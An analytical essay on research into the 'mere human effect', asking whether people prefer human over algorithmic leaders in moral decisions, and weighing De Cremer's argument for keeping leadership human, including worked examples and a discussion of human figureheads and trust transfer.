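In four experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, consumers thought better of a company when an AI did this job than when a human did. In one of them, 299 participants rated a bank 5.24 out of 7 on average with an AI in the role and 4.21 with a human. They also suspected the human of ulterior motives more than the AI (4.36 versus 3.02). All four scenarios mentioned a financial reason to cut corners, which gave participants grounds to distrust a human. The researchers then tried to make both look equally suspect by saying that the agent had put money before ethics in the past. Suspicion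 rose for both but stayed higher for the human, so this did not show whether suspected motives explain why the company was rated higher with an AI.

Their fifth experiment compared the two jobs directly. 302 Americans used a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI) to show which they thought would produce more ethical outcomes. Participants who read about a compliance job averaged 46.9, close to the midpoint, while those who read about a job that involved deciding the company's standards averaged 34.5, clearly favoring the human. In explaining their answers, 52% of the decision-making group said in some way that moral questions need a human, compared with 33% of the compliance group.

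This result limits the mere human effect to one kind of moral work, but is good support for it there. People tended to prefer the human when the company still had to decide what was right, which is closer to what McGuire and De Cremer's leader had to do.

### What defenders of the effect can reply

Defenders of the mere human effect can point out that McGuire and De Cremer's claim was about moral decisions, while several of the contrary results come from tasks without an open moral conflict. Someone who enforces a ban on forced labour doesn't have to decide whether forced labour is wrong. Sharing out work evenly is mostly a matter of planning, and Antoniou's economics questions each had one correct answer.

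This reply works well against the studies of compliance, economics answers and speaking up, but less well against the one on redistribution, where, as Chugunova and Luhan point out, what counts as fair depends on the observer's ideals. Defenders can answer that little was at stake, since participants earned about €9 on average, and that nobody had to choose between two serious wrongs. Both points are true, but many of the moral decisions real managers make are also routine, such as how to split a bonus within a team.

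Two of the experiments in *For Me or Against Me?* are also hard to reconcile with the reply. Participants imagined causing a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and then either an AI or a human resources manager decided their penalty. Blame and punishment are moral matters, yet participants who imagined losing their jobs thought the AI was fairer than the manager.

Restricting the effect to open moral conflicts also weakens the case for the strong version. If people preferred humans simply for being human, we would expect at least a slight preference on routine tasks too. A preference that depends on the task suggests that people consider what the task requires and whether a machine has it, as the weak version implies. To keep the strong version, its defenders would have to argue that people value having a human decide for its own sake only when morality is at stake.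 That is possible. Plenty of people, for example, would let a machine sort their post but want a person to give a funeral eulogy.

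## How the finding serves De Cremer's case for human leadership

De Cremer was defending human leadership before he and McGuire published their experiment. In *Leadership by Algorithm* (2020), he asked whether an AI boss could show the compassion, imagination and ethics of a good human one. The book grew partly out of his teaching. In a Psychology of Technology Institute interview about the book, he recalls senior executives asking why they should still study soft skills such as decision-making. They feared that machines would take over those tasks and thought they would be better off learning to code. De Cremer thought they were confusing what AI can do with what they were responsible for as leaders.

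### What he gives to algorithms and what he keeps for people

De Cremer's case depends on a distinction between management and leadership. He uses "management" to mean keeping an organisation stable through procedures and performance targets. Leadership deals with change, which involves deciding where the organisation should go, explaining why, and persuading people to follow.

De Cremer thinks algorithms can do nearly all of the work of management. He told Knowledge at Wharton that management by algorithm has "no limits" if management just means creating order and predictability with metrics. He expects AI to start as an adviser and slowly move into managers' jobs. Management suits AI because a well-run department is close to a closed system, in which the goals are fixed and the future looks much like the past. Software can work out which shift pattern gets a warehouse's orders packed fastest,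 but a leader should decide whether to close the warehouse and what the company would then owe the people who work there.

De Cremer argued for keeping leadership human partly because, he said, AI couldn't think in abstractions or make sense of moral grey areas. He also said it could produce new ideas but couldn't predict whether anyone would want them. His example is an experiment in which an AI invented pizzas, some attractive and some that few people would eat.

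This reason is weaker now, because De Cremer was describing the AI of around 2020 and machines have since become much better at abstract and open-ended work. He allowed for some of this, saying that machines would come closer to handling ambiguity as people do if researchers managed to train them the way we educate children.

Another reason is authenticity. De Cremer expects AI to recognise emotions in a face or voice and respond suitably, but he calls this a surface-level understanding because the machine doesn't care about anyone. "If you die today, AI does not worry about that," he told Knowledge at Wharton. He sometimes goes further and says that AI has no soul, which is hard to test. Many human bosses don't care much about their staff either. But he also said that people believe AI can't have an authentic sense of morality, and this belief matters for the mere human effect whether or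 not it is true. If employees prefer human leaders because they expect real moral feeling from them, De Cremer's account supports the weak version of the effect.

De Cremer also argues from responsibility. With Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, he published *AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it* (2021) and *The ethical AI—paradox: why better technology needs more and not less human responsibility* (2021). The title of *Machines are not moral role models* (2022), which he wrote alone, reflects the same conviction. Human responsibility grows as machines improve because companies hand better machines more decisions, and somebody still has to answer for each of them.

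De Cremer cites Amazon as an example of algorithmic management going wrong. He told the Psychology of Technology Institute that many Amazon workers leave because they feel treated like robots, and that algorithms can in some circumstances fire them without human involvement.

The example doesn't fit his distinction well, though. Firing someone for missing a target is management by his definition, since it applies a procedure to a number, and if algorithms can do almost any managerial task, he needs to explain why they shouldn't do this one. He gives a better test in the same interview, where he says people "will definitely not trust AI" with decisions that affect their own interests but will happily let it do routine tasks. Many of a manager's decisions affect somebody's interests. The experiment with McGuire fits this test better than it fits his distinction between management and leadership,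 because it is about decisions with moral consequences, which managers as well as leaders make.

### Three studies and one rule

De Cremer's rule is that algorithms advise and humans lead. The 2019 study by De Cremer and colleagues supports the first half. Its 136 participants expected to work with a partner they didn't know, and each received a score for how trustworthy that partner was. The score came either from an algorithm or from the leader of the study, who had supposedly talked to the partner for 15 minutes. Participants thought a human had better social skills for judging trustworthiness, but they didn't think the algorithm's information was less reliable. Asked which method they would rather use, 61% chose the AI. The 95% interval around that figure runs from about 53% to 69%, so the majority is probably real but may be slim.

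De Cremer and colleagues took this result, which appears to be evidence against a preference for humans, to show that algorithms can work as "trusted advisers" to human decision-makers. The algorithm only supplied information about a colleague and had no authority over the people who received it.

The two experiments by De Cremer and McGuire, with 237 and 684 participants, dealt directly with authority. Participants thought it unfair when the algorithm led and were willing to bear high financial costs to avoid it. This is more convincing than a rating of unfairness, which costs nothing to give. But they didn't want to exclude algorithms, and seemed to prefer a partnership that was about 60% human and 40% algorithm. De Cremer and McGuire infer that present and future employees share an implicit theory, an assumption they may never have put into words, that humans should lead and algorithms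 follow.

A 60–40 partnership is not quite the same thing as human leadership. Suppose it means a weighted average, and that a manager would pay someone a bonus of £1,000 while the algorithm would pay £2,000:

bonus = 0.6 × £1,000 + 0.4 × £2,000 = £1,400

The algorithm has raised the bonus by £400, and neither it nor the manager has decided the amount alone. If the manager leads, she can consider the algorithm's recommendation and still pay £1,000, or change her mind and pay the full £2,000. So the preferred split supports a substantial role for algorithms, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the two disagree.

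It is also unclear whether people in such studies want human leaders or just want to stay in charge themselves. De Cremer and McGuire asked how people would like to collaborate with an algorithm, so those who wanted "the human" to lead may have been thinking of themselves. *Human–AI collaboration* similarly reports an experiment in which people preferred an AI teammate that deferred to them and left them something meaningful to contribute, which doesn't imply that they would like a human boss.

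The experiment on the mere human effect is probably most useful to De Cremer's case because it shows that people prefer humans to algorithms when they are being led as well as when they are leading. "Employee 2" had no control to lose, because somebody else chose the sponsor either way, but participants still thought better of the decision when a human leader made it.

Together with the 2019 study, the result also suggests that people mind an algorithm being in charge more than they mind it being involved, so they would let one assess a colleague but not run the company. The comparison can't prove this, because one study was about a partner's reliability and the other about a moral dilemma. Bigman and Gray's work supports the idea, since they found that people objected less to a machine in moral decisions when it only advised. De Cremer and McGuire could test it by giving the same algorithm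 the same dilemma twice, once as adviser and once as leader.

### From what employees prefer to what companies should do

Other research shows that whether employees prefer human leaders depends on the task and the outcome. Even when they do, it doesn't follow that humans decide better or more justly. Many employees once preferred male bosses, but that was a poor reason to keep women out of management.

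Two pieces of research give this objection some support, although neither is a published criticism of De Cremer and applying them to his argument is an extrapolation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* is a meta-analysis. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a human made the final decision after getting input from AI, which is almost exactly De Cremer's arrangement. Combining the two improved performance when humans alone were better than the AI, but adding the human led to substantial losses when the AI was better. The gap between them can be large. In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%.

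The meta-analysis suggests this may be because people who outperform an algorithm overall are also better at knowing when to rely on it. If so, human leadership worsens results most where the algorithm is strongest, and it will do so on more tasks as AI improves.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) study fairness. They use a formal model and a laboratory experiment to show that a biased human decision-maker can reverse the usual relationships between an algorithm's design and the resulting decisions. For instance, if a company hides applicants' sex from its software to make the recommendations fairer, a manager who sees the applicants' names and has the last word may bring the bias back, and testing the software alone wouldn't reveal this.

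The objection is strong for tasks like these, where someone can check the decisions, and weaker for the kind of dilemma McGuire and De Cremer used.

De Cremer can reply that a leader's decision has to work on people, and that it works badly if they resist it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm decides correctly 80% of the time but staff follow only half of its decisions, while a human decides correctly 70% of the time and staff follow 90%:

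algorithm: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of decisions both correct and followed

human: 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of decisions both correct and followed

The human leader is less accurate than the algorithm but gets more correct decisions carried out, by 23 percentage points. However, staff also follow the human's mistakes more often, in 27% of all decisions against 10% for the algorithm. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct decision does good, the human's lead shrinks to 6 points. Acceptance by staff increases the effect of a leader's good and bad decisions alike, so it can't replace good judgement.

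The reply also depends on the acceptance gap being large and lasting. Harvard Business Review's *When Creating an AI Strategy, Don't Overlook Employee Perception* (2026) gives some reason to think it might last. It says automation often leads to long-term declines in trust and in retention of talented staff, whereas using AI to augment people's work builds engagement. But people's implicit theories about who should lead come partly from experience, so employees who grow up with algorithmic managers may hold different ones.

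De Cremer's argument from responsibility is more secure because it doesn't depend on preferences. If an algorithm dismisses someone unfairly, that person needs somebody who can explain the decision, reverse it and take the blame. This would be true even if every employee preferred the algorithm. The mere human effect therefore adds nothing to this argument, and although it makes human leadership easier to introduce, it doesn't justify it.

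Responsibility is also hard to arrange in practice. CEC European Managers' *European Managers Put Human Judgement and Responsible Leadership at the Centre* (2026) describes a conference in Malta that November, attended by about 100 people from businesses, European institutions, universities and managers' organisations. Its central question was how managers can "remain genuinely responsible" for decisions that AI increasingly influences.

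### The manager who only signs

The mere human effect could also help a company evade responsibility. If people trust a leader for being human, the company could let an algorithm make every decision and pay a person to sign off. For example, a regional manager could put their name to 300 automated performance scores in a morning without contributing any judgement. This objection follows from the finding and doesn't come from a published critic.

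A figurehead who only signs an algorithm's decisions would probably fail if employees knew about it, because the participants preferred a human who made the decision. On the strong version of the effect, people value a human decision, and the figurehead hasn't made one. On the weak version, they expect the leader to understand what is at stake and feel for the people affected, and the figurehead may not even have read the file. On both versions, using a figurehead depends on hiding how the company reached its decision, which isn't difficult because employees rarely see their bosses make decisions.

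For a company that cares only about accuracy and acceptance, a human figurehead who secretly follows the algorithm may be the best option. Where the algorithm is better than people, a human with real power to overrule it would reduce accuracy. A figurehead keeps the algorithm's accuracy and gains the acceptance people give a human leader. The only objections concern honesty and responsibility. De Cremer clearly wants more than a figurehead, since he says humans must know the limits of AI and step in to take responsibility. But the mere human effect doesn't support that requirement, because participants in the experiment could judge only what they had learned about the leader, and a well-hidden figurehead would look the same to them as a leader with real power.

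HKUST Business Review advises organisations to be open about any human involvement behind an AI manager. Such openness would also expose figureheads if companies had to say how much the human did. Researchers could study how much involvement employees want by adapting a design from *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*. In that paper, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked about government decisions such as school admissions under four arrangements: full human discretion, machine predictions with high human involvement, machine predictions with low human involvement, and full automation. In a company, the low-involvement arrangement would resemble a manager who only signs off on the machine's decisions.

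A leader can also become a figurehead without anyone planning it. De Cremer told Knowledge at Wharton that algorithms now tell people what their taste is and that most people comply without much questioning. He gave this as a reason to worry about algorithms in leadership positions, but it applies equally to the human leaders who are supposed to overrule them.

### If humility adds nothing, why train better leaders?

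De Cremer wants better leaders as well as human ones. He told Knowledge at Wharton that we pay too little attention to training leaders in business and politics, and that this training should start with teaching children to take other people's perspectives and accept responsibility. Yet in his own experiment with McGuire, a leader described as humble did no better than one with no description. If employees are content with any human leader, a company might reasonably ask what it would gain from a better one.

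The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from humility. Even if humility had no effect, training could still be useful, because the experiment measured what people thought of a decision and training is supposed to improve the decision itself. If employees readily accept leaders who have shown no sign of virtue, they have little protection against bad ones, which makes a leader's actual character more important.

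Humility may also matter when an employee wants to challenge a decision, since complaining to a boss who never admits a mistake is pointless. It should matter more there than in the experiment, where the leader had already chosen the sponsor and a willingness to listen could make little difference.

McGuire and De Cremer have pursued this idea for years, at least since the draft on automated performance reviews that McGuire listed in 2021. In 2022, they spoke with Devesh Narayanan about humble leadership and voice, meaning the chance to speak up, at the Academy of Management symposium *In AI We Trust*. In 2023, McGuire presented a "trust transfer model" of AI with De Cremer and another colleague. Singapore Management University's list of McGuire's publications now includes a paper that combines these topics, *How leaders build employee trust in artificial intelligence: voice opportunities,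 humility, and trust transfer* (McGuire, De Cremer and Narayanan, 2026).

Trust transfer means that trust in one party extends to another connected with it. An employee who trusts her manager may come to trust the software the manager uses. In the version with voice, an algorithm evaluates her work and she can tell a human leader that the evaluation is wrong. She trusts the process more if that leader is the kind who listens. These titles convey the idea but not the size of the effect, so we can't tell from them whether humility makes a big difference or a small one.

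Other researchers have had similar ideas. *You, Me, and the AI* proposes that employees trust an AI teammate more or less depending on how much a human teammate trusts it. In *How do employees form initial trust in artificial intelligence*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 426 people on an AI system for human resources in China. They varied, among other things, whether participants got an explanation of the AI, and their title sums up the lesson as "hard to explain but leaders help".

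The 2022 and 2026 papers can both be right, because the first describes a humble human who decides in place of an algorithm, and the second describes one who stands between an algorithm and the staff. The second arrangement is closer to what De Cremer recommends, with the algorithm assisting and the human in charge. His work has also moved in that direction. In *Leading AI Adoption in Organizations*, Schweitzer, Narayanan, McGuire and De Cremer (2025) take an approach they call "behavioral" and "human-centered" to how leaders should bring AI into a company. De Cremer had already told the Psychology of Technology Institute, in the interview about his book, that a leader's first responsibility would be to explain to employees why the company uses AI, what value it brings and how it works.

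A humble leader who hears complaints and can act on them is the opposite of a figurehead. But trust transfer has its own risk. Because the trust comes from the leader and not from the software's record, a popular manager could win acceptance for an evaluation system that is biased or simply bad. To guard against this, the leader would need to know how often the system is wrong and tell the staff the error rate, and employees who complain would need to see some evaluations change.
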